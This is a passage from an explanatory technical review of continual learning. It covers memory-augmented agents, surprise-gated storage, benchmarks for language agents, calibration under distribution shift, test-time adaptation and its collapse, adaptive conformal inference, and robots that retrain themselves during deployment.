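*Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) puts the Titans memory into an agent that learns from recorded episodes (offline reinforcement learning). In the main test, X-Maze, the agent sees up to ten instructions, each one of ten kinds. It waits for a signal, then has to repeat them in order. By then, the instructions are outside its attention window. The agent loses 1 point for each mistake, so a perfect score is 0, and random answers to ten instructions score about −9.

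The agent could remember information for up to 20 times the length of that window. After training on waits of 96 to 100 steps, the best version still scored perfectly on waits of 175 steps. But it needed good cues. It made no mistakes when each instruction came with a number that reappeared when it was time to repeat that instruction. Given only a signal to start, it scored about −5.7, because nothing in the signal matched the keys under which it had stored the instructions.

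With momentum, all five training runs learned to handle waits of about 50 steps, and two of the five learned waits of about 100. Without it, no run learned either in the same training time. In one successful run, the forgetting gate stayed near 0.3, so after 21 updates the memory should have kept only 0.7<sup>21</sup> of the original write, or 0.06 percent. But one part of the memory carried over about 95 percent of S from each update to the next.

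If both settings stay constant and nothing else enters the memory, a write of size 1 grows to about 2.5 after five updates, because the lingering surprise keeps adding to it. After 21 updates, it is still about 1.3. This fits the one-parameter example, in which momentum kept writing an old input. The early growth also fits Waide and Lieck's explanation that some agents failed at waits shorter than those they had trained on because the stored signal was not yet strong enough.

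Every version failed when the wait was much longer. Waide and Lieck think the main cause is forgetting, because each update changes the memory's weights a little even when there is nothing worth storing. An agent called ELMUR, which rewrites only one memory slot at a time, has handled a simpler maze with corridors of a million steps, though no one has compared the two directly.

Decision Titan's memory also resets at the start of every episode. The weights change during use, but the changes last for only one episode, much as a chatbot's context lasts for only one conversation.

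### Records that later learning cannot overwrite

Storing memories as separate records avoids this gradual damage. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes a system called Surprise-Gated Memory. It is built on a frozen encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small predictor estimates the full embedding from a partly hidden view. Its error is the surprise score, and the system stores the embedding only if the score exceeds a threshold. During occasional "sleep" phases, the system replays old and new records together to train a simple classifier.

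Mouchon first checked whether the score could separate images of known classes from images of new ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new image scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.93 to 1.0, depending on how many classes it had trained on (10 to 400).

The main test used 1,000 classes of photographs, which arrived as 50 tasks of 20 classes each. At the end, Mouchon measured accuracy on the five oldest tasks, using two different encoders:

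| How the classifier learned | DINOv2 encoder | I-JEPA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 65.8% | 25.9% |
| With sleep phases | 83.5% | 77.2% |
| All classes together | 84.4% | 78.5% |

This result is mostly due to replay. In a separate set of runs with DINOv2, the system reached 83.7 percent accuracy when it stored every example and 84.2 percent when it stored only the surprising ones, about half of the total. Storing only the surprising examples therefore saved space without meaningfully improving accuracy. Mouchon did not report a test that stored a random half of the examples, and in the experiments on SuRe, random selection often did nearly as well as selection by surprise. Replaying only the last five tasks gave 41.2 percent, which was worse than no replay.

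Each of these figures comes from a single run. The threshold depends on the surprise scores of familiar images, and Mouchon did not test what happens when those images change. In that case, the system might treat everything as new and fill its store.

### A model that asks

Mouchon's second system uses a similar novelty score to control how a chatbot that can see images responds. It calculates the score by comparing each image or question with its stored records. If the score is below 0.35, the chatbot receives an instruction to answer confidently from the stored fact. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it offers a guess and says that it is unsure. Above 0.65, it describes what it can see, says that the thing is new to it, and asks the user to explain. The system then stores the explanation.

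The novelty score had to be calibrated because the encoder gives even unrelated items a similarity of about 0.72. At first, a completely new image scored only 0.39, and the chatbot started to make things up. Mouchon corrected for this by measuring how similar unrelated items usually are. After that, known items scored about 0.14 and new ones about 1.

In a test with 15 taught and 15 untaught concepts, repeated with eight different selections, the separate detector reached an AUROC of 0.966. The chatbot's own confidence ratings, given in words, scored 0.618. The probability it gave to the answer "yes, I know" scored 0.292, worse than chance, because that probability was as high for invented concepts as for real ones.

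The detector had an advantage because the concepts counted as known were the ones in its own store. The chatbot had to assess its general knowledge, and its training may have covered some of the untaught people and places. So the test shows that the system can identify what it has been taught, which is easier than identifying what is true.

After learning 50 facts and going through a sleep phase, the system answered 99.2 percent of questions about them correctly, even though Mouchon had cleared the conversation. Stored facts also override what the chatbot learned in training. This let a user correct its figure for the height of Mont Blanc, but the chatbot would presumably have stored a wrong figure too.

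### Choosing what a robot should remember

A robot that patrols for hours can't keep all its video, and it doesn't know what people will ask about later. Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, had a robot memory save short episodes at surprising moments. An encoder called V-JEPA-2 summarises the latest 64 video frames as 1,024 numbers. The system then compares the new summary, *z*, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of recent ones:

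*s* = average over all 1,024 numbers of |*z* − μ| / σ

It saves an episode wherever *s* peaks well above its usual level. Each episode contains eight frames, the time and the robot's position. The researchers describe *s* as a form of Bayesian surprise. Under their simple bell-curve model, Bayesian and Shannon surprise differ only by a scale factor and a term that doesn't depend on the new observation.

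The V-JEPA-2 encoder reduces the noisy TV problem. Leaves moving in the wind constantly change the pixels in unpredictable ways, but the encoder represents little of this movement because it learned to represent the parts of a scene that help predict other parts.

The team added these episodes to an existing system that builds a map of objects and places. A language model then used the memory to answer questions about seven long recordings. In the comparison, the other kinds of stored episode had the same storage budget:

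| Memory | Correct answers | Error in position | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.79 min |
| Map and episodes at fixed intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.94 min |
| Map and episodes at random moments | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 1.97 min |
| Map and surprising episodes | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.51 min |

More than half of the improvement in correct answers came from having any stored images. Surprise mattered more for questions about where and when something happened, since the other two methods made the timing errors worse. One question was about the hat of a person who had held a door open for the robot. The system had kept the images it needed because the door opening had counted as surprising. Overall, it stored only 1.7 percent of the frames.

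This is better evidence for surprise than the image-classification test, because Gorlo and colleagues also tested random storage. But the method detects sudden changes relative to the last few moments. A leak that slowly flooded a corridor might never produce a peak, because the mean would shift with it.

### How much language agents gain from experience

Answering questions about past experience is easier than using that experience to act better. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the names mean should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway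 through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

In another series, the agent maps radio transmitters from 90 scans. Transmitters often go silent for long periods, so an agent that considers only the current scan will miss the silent ones. The other four series cover software, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

A high score doesn't prove that an agent has learned, because a strong model may do well from the start. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every task. They defined

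gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If an agent scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.6, or 25 percent. They also reported a reward on a scale where 0 is GPT-5.4 without experience and 100 percent is the maximum. These are some of the results:

| Model and memory | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
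|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The model writes its own notes in the notepad. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a list of lessons. All three update after each step or task, whether or not anything surprising happened.

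Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched the full history in gain and cost when both used the same model. Each series also had only tens of tasks, and over months of use a full history would become expensive or stop fitting into the context. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

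The researchers also split the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first task after conditions change, when an agent can rely only on older knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, when it can also learn from feedback under the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well. Sonnet had the most plasticity when it had its full history or ran in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, even though everything it had seen was still in its context. It apparently gave too much weight to recent events.

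Many agents also held on to early mistakes after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the disease studies, no system learned much, apparently because chance correlations misled them.

### Whether later tasks can use the memories

Some benchmarks may underestimate how much memory helps because their tasks have little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary series of tasks with series designed so that later tasks reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or working methods. It measures how much earlier experience helps on later tasks in coding, online research and reasoning about language.

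Different kinds of memory performed almost the same on the ordinary series. The series with reusable parts showed much more clearly which designs helped an agent learn something new. On ordinary series and on separate test tasks, gains were often small, and some memories made the agent worse. Shu and colleagues' own memory design, MemProbe, tries to limit this by filtering out unreliable experiences before storing them.

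An agent with a shared memory can still apply a lesson too broadly. In an example from *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, a rule for fixing errors at the boundaries of a range later appears in the instructions for a sorting problem. An agent could use surprise to recognize that it has something to learn from a failure, but not to determine how widely the lesson applies.

One remedy is to test changes before keeping them. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) found that repeated automatic improvements to an agent added up only when the process checked that the agent had not become worse at what it could already do. Such checks are still needed when moving the lessons into the model's weights. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that when existing methods did this over several rounds,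 the model's abilities progressively collapsed.

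## Miscalibration and drift when a model adapts to unfamiliar inputs

Most of the methods so far use a prediction error or a surprise score to decide what to learn. Both depend on how confident the model was, so a model with misplaced confidence will learn from the wrong things. If the model also trains on its own predictions, each update can make the problem worse.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, makes 100 predictions. Its confidence in each one is the probability it gives to the class it chose. This table groups the predictions by confidence:

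| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105

A forecast with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better, and only a perfect forecast scores zero.

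### Why a network can be confident about something it has never seen

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks make predictions with near-total confidence when an input is far enough from the training data.

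The units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for every class changes along a straight line as the input changes. Going far enough in one direction always leads into a region that never ends, and from there the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. With two classes and a gap of *z*, the network's confidence is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

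A gap of 0.5 between two classes' scores gives a confidence of 0.62. At ten times the distance, the gap is about 5 and the confidence is 0.993, although the network was trained on nothing like this input. The proof requires only that no two classes' scores change at exactly the same rate within a region, which is almost always true.

Pixel values have limits, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured the confidence of networks trained on images. A network trained on ten classes of photographs had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of those classes. None of its ten answers could be right for pictures of house numbers or random noise, but its average confidence was still 0.80 on the house numbers and 0.83 on the noise.

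They then trained the network to give low confidence on noise, including the variations that had made it most confident. Its confidence fell to 0.26 on house numbers and 0.10 on noise, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But its confidence stayed at 0.76 on photographs of a hundred other classes, which look much more like the training data and are probably closer to what a deployed agent will meet.

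A confident mistake produces high surprise only if the agent receives the right answer. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong one of two classes. If it then receives the correct label, the Shannon surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. Without the label, it can use only the uncertainty of its own prediction, which engineers usually measure as entropy. Here the entropy is 0.056 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even guess, so it gives no sign of the mistake.

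### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm occurs when an agent is wrong but unsurprised, as the gripper robot would be if a wet object looked dry on its camera. A false alarm occurs when harmless variation surprises the agent, as a new label on an easy-to-hold box could.

Shannon surprise is prone to false alarms, as the parked BMW example showed. Wang and colleagues, who proposed mutual information surprise, describe a remedy that subtracts the surprise of the most probable outcome from that of the observed outcome. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the result is zero for every throw. But the remedy works only if the agent already knows the true probabilities.

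If an agent flags any image on which its confidence is below a threshold, raising the threshold reduces missed alarms but adds false ones. Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that the ordinary photograph network would flag only 5 percent of familiar images. At that setting, it failed to flag 78 percent of the house numbers. After the extra training on noise, it failed to flag only 12 percent, so better confidence estimates can reduce missed alarms without adding false ones.

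### Confidence under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) wrote the standard study of calibration under distribution shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered inputs. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. As the shift increased, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse with every method they used.

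These are the calibration errors for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, across all the distorted versions:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant, which engineers choose using data from the training distribution. It worked well for small shifts but much less well for large ones, and on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Dropout makes many predictions with different units switched off and averages them.

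An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. These networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under larger shifts, so size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's better calibration. Five networks gave most of the improvement, but running five takes five times as much computation as running one. On the advertising data, ensembles had the best Brier scores at most levels of shift, but their calibration error was only about average.

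Language models have similar problems. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports worse calibration on complex tasks and on tasks unlike the training data. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Hard tasks aren't necessarily unfamiliar, though, and outsiders rarely know exactly what a language model was trained on.

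Some models are much better calibrated than others. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), many models gave very high confidence almost regardless of the question, but Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.8 percent of questions correctly with an average confidence of 83.8 percent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.027. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and two had better Brier scores than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

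Training can improve calibration, and some of the improvement carries over to new tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence on maths problems, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, though clear errors remained. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a new method cut calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08 when the language of the questions changed. Another version of the method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the models' raw probabilities when the maths problems changed. As in Ovadia and colleagues' study seven years earlier, good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

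### Adapting without labels

A deployed model often gets plenty of new inputs but no correct answers. Test-time adaptation is a kind of test-time training that uses only those inputs. The best-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. After predicting a batch of images, Tent changes the network to lower the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *p*<sub>c</sub>

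Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of class *c*. In effect, the network trains itself to be more confident, because confident predictions are more often right and corrupted images tend to raise entropy.

Tent changes only the layers that normalise signals inside the network. It calculates the mean and spread of each signal from the current batch, then adjusts a scale and a shift by gradient descent. The scales and shifts make up less than 1 percent of the parameters. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, recalculating only the means and spreads gave an error rate of 49.9 percent, and Tent reduced it to 44.0 percent.

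A two-class example shows the risk. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to the wrong class, so the score gap *z* in favour of that class is 0.405. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on the entropy changes the gap as follows:

*z* ← *z* + *z* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The added term has the same sign as *z*, so whichever class is ahead gets further ahead. The formula doesn't contain the right answer. If someone supplied it, ordinary training would instead use *z* ← *z* − *p*. This is the probability of the wrong class under each rule:

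| Updates | Learning from its own prediction | Learning from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Tent can't adjust one prediction in isolation, because all the images in a batch share the same scales and shifts. If most predictions are right, the shared change can correct some of the wrong ones, which helps explain the good results on ImageNet-C. When most are wrong, it can make some of the correct ones wrong too. For example, Tent raised the error rate of a network trained on handwritten digits from 71.3 to 79.8 percent when the network was tested on house numbers.

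Calibration can get worse even when the inputs stop changing. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on images with a single kind of noise, and calibration error tripled. In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), lowering entropy raised confidence fastest on the most corrupted images, where the model should have been least sure. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that calibration error tended to rise as adapted models became more accurate than the original.

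One remedy is to estimate confidence separately. Nam and colleagues slightly alter the features that carry an image's style, such as its overall colour and texture, and check whether the prediction changes. If 15 of 20 altered versions get the same answer, the method starts with a confidence of 0.75 and can lower it if the model shows signs of collapse. This cut calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional corrections. The method doesn't correct the predictions, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version will still seem reliable.

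Another remedy uses the original model as a reference. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) restored the original level of uncertainty wherever adaptation had reduced it. In one test, this gave a calibration error of 5.2 percent, compared with 11.8 percent when the method corrected only predictions that had become less certain. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), the best versions of a small pretrained repair module also had lower calibration error than earlier adaptation methods.

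### Collapse and resetting

Early tests of these methods were short. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test ten times as long as the previous one, with 7.5 million images per run. Each image had two kinds of corruption, and one gradually faded as the other grew stronger. The researchers kept the difficulty steady for the original model, so a fall in accuracy would show that adaptation was doing damage. They defined collapse as doing worse than the original, unadapted model.

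Their own method, also called RDumb, lowers entropy but returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. These are some of the average accuracies at three levels of difficulty:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New means and spreads only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
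| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent's collapse is a clear case of drift. Recalculating the means and spreads for each batch was much safer, probably because errors from one batch couldn't carry over to the next. EATA ignores very uncertain predictions and penalises changes to important weights. Of the earlier methods that trained the network's weights, only EATA avoided collapse in this comparison, but it collapsed when Press and colleagues tried it with a different type of network.

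Resetting works because the model adapts faster than it degrades. The underlying method's accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 200 steps, then gradually declined. The reset interval mattered little, since accuracy was 46.0 percent with resets every 500 steps and 46.4 percent with resets every 2,000. The network's weights also kept growing, but the growth became dramatic only after the collapse, too late to serve as a warning.

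A reset also erases useful learning. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore reset only when the model seems to be at risk of collapse. A collapsing model assigns almost everything to a few classes, so they measure how concentrated its predictions are in each batch. When the concentration rises above its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and they reset more layers when the difference is larger. On the hardest version of the long test, this raised accuracy to 22.2 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for periodic resets and 12.5 percent for the same adaptation method without resets.

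Without labels, this method can't distinguish a collapsing model from a run of similar inputs, such as an hour in which a robot sees only jars. False alarms seem to do little harm here, though. When Lim and colleagues made the system more sensitive, it made more unnecessary resets, but accuracy improved.

Many other methods use a pair of models. A student learns from a teacher's predictions, while the teacher slowly follows the student:

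teacher ← 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student

Averaging the student's weights into the teacher should smooth out errors, but it also shrinks the original model's share of the teacher. That share is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* steps, which is 37 percent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000. By then, the teacher has picked up the student's errors and feeds them back to the student.

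Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that a teacher that keeps updating during adaptation only delays collapse. With one simple training objective, accuracy was 27.3 percent on a standard series of corruptions but fell to 7.9 percent when the series ran 20 times. With a frozen teacher, accuracy rose from 28.8 to 31.3 percent. The frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't get worse over time. Across four published methods, 21 of 40 long runs ended at least one percentage point below the original model's accuracy. Freezing the teacher reduced this to three.

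A frozen teacher, however, limits how much the student can learn. In one long test, CoTTA reached 52.8 percent with a moving teacher and only 35.4 percent with a frozen one. Among the methods Sójka and colleagues compared, RDumb still had the best average accuracy with batches of 64 images, but a frozen-teacher method did best with batches of ten.

### Learning from outcomes and learning from guesses

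These remedies limit the damage from wrong guesses, but they can't identify which guesses were wrong. Robots in two factories could receive identical camera images even though the shiny objects are wet in one factory and dry in the other. A robot that learns only from the images and its own predictions would make the same updates in both factories, so it must end up wrong about the objects in one of them. If it also tried to grip the objects, it would get different results in each factory and could learn whether they are wet or dry.

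An agent without labels may still have outcomes to learn from. A language model can compare its predicted next word with the actual one, and a robot can compare a predicted image with the next one from its camera. In both cases, the target comes from outside the model. In temporal-difference learning, the target combines real rewards with the agent's own estimates, which can diverge if too few real outcomes correct them.

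Learning from a model's own guesses can still work when the guesses are good. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) applied an idea like Tent's to language models, rewarding them for confidence in their own answers. A related method has a model answer a question several times and rewards the most common answer. This makes the model more consistent if the most common answer is usually right, but it rewards a mistake if, for example, six of ten attempts share it.

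### Adjusting uncertainty after each outcome

When outcomes arrive, an agent can use them to correct its confidence even if it can't fix its predictions. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced one way to do this, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. The method builds on conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set or range of answers that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time.

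Suppose the electricity forecaster from the first section is meant to give price ranges that miss on only 10 percent of days. It makes each range wide enough to have covered 90 percent of its past errors. This works if future errors resemble past ones, but after a distribution shift the ranges may be far too narrow.

The adaptive version changes the error level it aims for after every outcome:

new level = old level + *k* × (target − miss)

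The target is 0.1, *miss* is 1 if the true price fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and *k* sets the speed of adjustment. A lower level produces a wider range. With *k* = 0.05, each hit raises the level by 0.005 and each miss lowers it by 0.045:

| Day | Level used | Share of past errors covered | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Miss | 0.060 |
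| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Miss | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Hit | 0.020 |

If the level falls below 0, the range includes every possible price, so it can't miss and the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the range is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays bounded. Since nine hits raise it as much as one miss lowers it, the long-run miss rate has to approach 10 percent.

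Adding up all the changes over *T* days shows how closely it does so:

average miss rate − target = (first level − last level) / (*k* × *T*)

With a first level of 0.1 and *k* = 0.05, the difference after 1,000 days is at most about 0.02, so the miss rate will be between roughly 8 and 12 percent. This holds however prices change, even if the forecasting model is terrible, though a bad model gets wider ranges.

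But the guarantee covers only the average error rate. If the gripper robot predicts that every grip will hold, and one object in ten is wet and slips, it will be wrong 10 percent of the time, as intended, but wrong about every wet object. The method also reacts only after a miss, so the first predictions after a sudden change may be badly overconfident. A larger *k* shortens this delay but makes the ranges fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

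It also needs feedback on whether each prediction was right. The electricity forecaster gets this every day, but a robot that no longer grips objects it predicts it would drop gets no feedback on those predictions.

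## Robots and industrial systems that learn while in use

Many deployed systems get regular feedback. A ride-hailing company records which rides its drivers complete, and a code editor records which suggestions programmers accept. Researchers disagree about whether such systems should keep learning from this feedback or learn only when engineers retrain them.

### The case for never freezing an agent

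In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) use the term "measurable deployment" for situations where an agent has too little capacity, data or computing time to find the best policy but still receives a reward it can trust. They argue that such an agent should never stop learning, except in cases like checkers, where a program has already solved the game and further learning can't win it any more matches.

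They describe four ways in which an agent's world can change after deployment:

- The agent's own actions change it. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content may change what its users like.
- Conditions outside the agent's control change, as when hardware ages or a market shifts.
- The goal changes, because the law or the owner's priorities have changed.
- Something turns up that training never covered, such as a rare disaster that the agent had treated as impossible.

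A change of goal might show up only in the reward, since everything else the agent observes could stay the same.

Behdin and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simulated pendulum that rusts. The agent has to swing a rod upright and hold it there while the joint gets steadily stiffer. One agent used a temporal-difference method and learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. A second agent used copies of the first agent's policy, saved every 30,000 steps and then frozen. The later copies did as well as the learning agent when there was no rust, but fell behind when there was, because a policy learned at low friction didn't push hard enough. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

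The result depends on how fast the rust grows compared with how often a new copy arrives. Copies saved every 3,000 steps would presumably have lagged much less, so the experiment is stronger evidence against infrequent retraining than against retraining in general.

### The case for scheduled retraining

Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before release, and people then use the same policy that was tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy becomes unsafe as conditions change, unless people step in. They are right that freezing a policy carries risks too, but this doesn't show whether those risks are greater than the risks of letting it keep learning.

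They also concede that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who decides when to retrain, a question the big world hypothesis does not answer.

*When to Retrain* (2026) found that retraining on a fixed schedule was more robust than retraining whenever a change was detected if there was a long delay before the new model was ready. This is likely because conditions can change again during the delay, which in industry often lasts hours or days. The ranking of the strategies also changed when the models learned from each example between retrainings, so there may be no single strategy that works best for every system.

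GitHub takes the more cautious approach with the edit suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, and each has to pass offline tests, then a trial by GitHub's own staff, then an online experiment with users.

### A robot that retrains itself after a surprise

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, built an agent that decides when to start and stop learning. It uses DreamerV3, a successor to the DreamerV2 agent that was compared with WorldCloner, and it also trains largely inside its own world model.

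After ordinary training, the world model keeps predicting the next 15 steps while the robot works. For each sensor reading *x*, the program then calculates

error in *x* = (1/15) × Σ |predicted *x* − observed *x*|

The average over all readings is the observation residual. The same calculation for rewards gives the reward residual. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation of both, and if either residual moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, it starts finetuning. The robot keeps working while its new experience updates the world model, which trains the policy. Experience from before the change stays out of the replay buffer because it may no longer be accurate.

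Deciding when to stop is harder. Besides the reward and the two residuals, the program monitors three training signals. Dynamics loss measures the error in the model's predictions of how a situation will develop, and value loss measures the error in its estimates of long-term reward. Advantage magnitude measures how much the agent is still finding better actions than it expected. The program waits for these measures to settle because any one of them can be misleading. For example, a policy may appear to have finished learning only because the world model doesn't yet contain the difficult situations. Domberg and Schildbach give a numerical threshold for starting but none for stopping, and they say the right time to stop depends on the application.

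They tested the method on three robots, of which only the model car was real:

| Robot | Sudden change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | Gear ratio of one random joint halved | Most measures near their old levels in under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) |
| Simulated four-legged ANYmal | Three motors in one hind leg cut to a third of their speed | Steady walking after 5,000 steps on average (4 minutes) |
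| Real car, one-tenth scale | Move from simulation to a real track | Stable driving after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes) |
| The same car | Socks over the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps |

When the car moved to the real track, its observation residual jumped immediately. The car drove jerkily, got too close to the walls and crashed. After its driving became stable, it kept learning to drive faster and take corners more tightly. Finetuning ended after about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, when the reward was close to its level in simulation.

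The socks sometimes made the car spin out in corners, and its reward fell by about 20 percent, but the observation residual hardly changed. The model had become much worse at predicting how fast the car was turning, but averaging that error with the errors for the other readings probably hid the change. If there were 20 readings with equal errors and one error grew fivefold, the average would rise by only 20 percent. The car eventually learned to drive a little slower.

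In one ANYmal run, the measures never settled and the program ended its recovery attempt. Detecting such a failure is useful because the robot could then stop and wait for a mechanic. Domberg and Schildbach show this run separately from the nine in their averages, so the recovery time in the table seems to cover only successful runs. They also report no repeated runs with the car.

Like the patrol robot's surprise score, the trigger could miss a slow change, such as gradual rusting in a joint like the pendulum's, and these tests included only sudden changes. The trigger could also go off too often. If ordinary residuals followed a bell curve, about one step in 370 would cross the threshold, or roughly one every 18 seconds for the car. Domberg and Schildbach found that a fully trained model's residuals stayed largely flat, but they don't report a false-alarm rate.

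The most informative missing comparison is with an agent that learns all the time, as the streaming learners did. The tests show that a robot can use surprise to start learning, but without that comparison they can't show that waiting for a surprise is better than learning continuously.

Domberg and Schildbach did not try to preserve old skills. If someone took the socks off, the car might have to relearn its faster driving. They also say that the robot must make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and that this usually rules out this kind of learning in real use. The surprise-based learning robot of 2008 could rewrite a rule after a single failure, but in a far simpler world.

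### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Factory records cover much longer periods than these robot tests. Feuerriegel's Bosch study, which found that continual learning had a cost advantage, used five years of records.

Feuerriegel has also worked with researchers at Bosch on a method for factories that can't store their old data. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, describe this method, ReCL, which recovers approximate training examples from the network itself. Under certain conditions, training pushes a network's weights towards a weighted sum of the gradients that its training examples produce. ReCL works backwards from this. It starts with random inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* and adjusts them, along with scaling factors λ<sub>i</sub>, to make the following quantity small:

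‖θ − Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub>Φ(θ; *x<sub>i</sub>*)‖²

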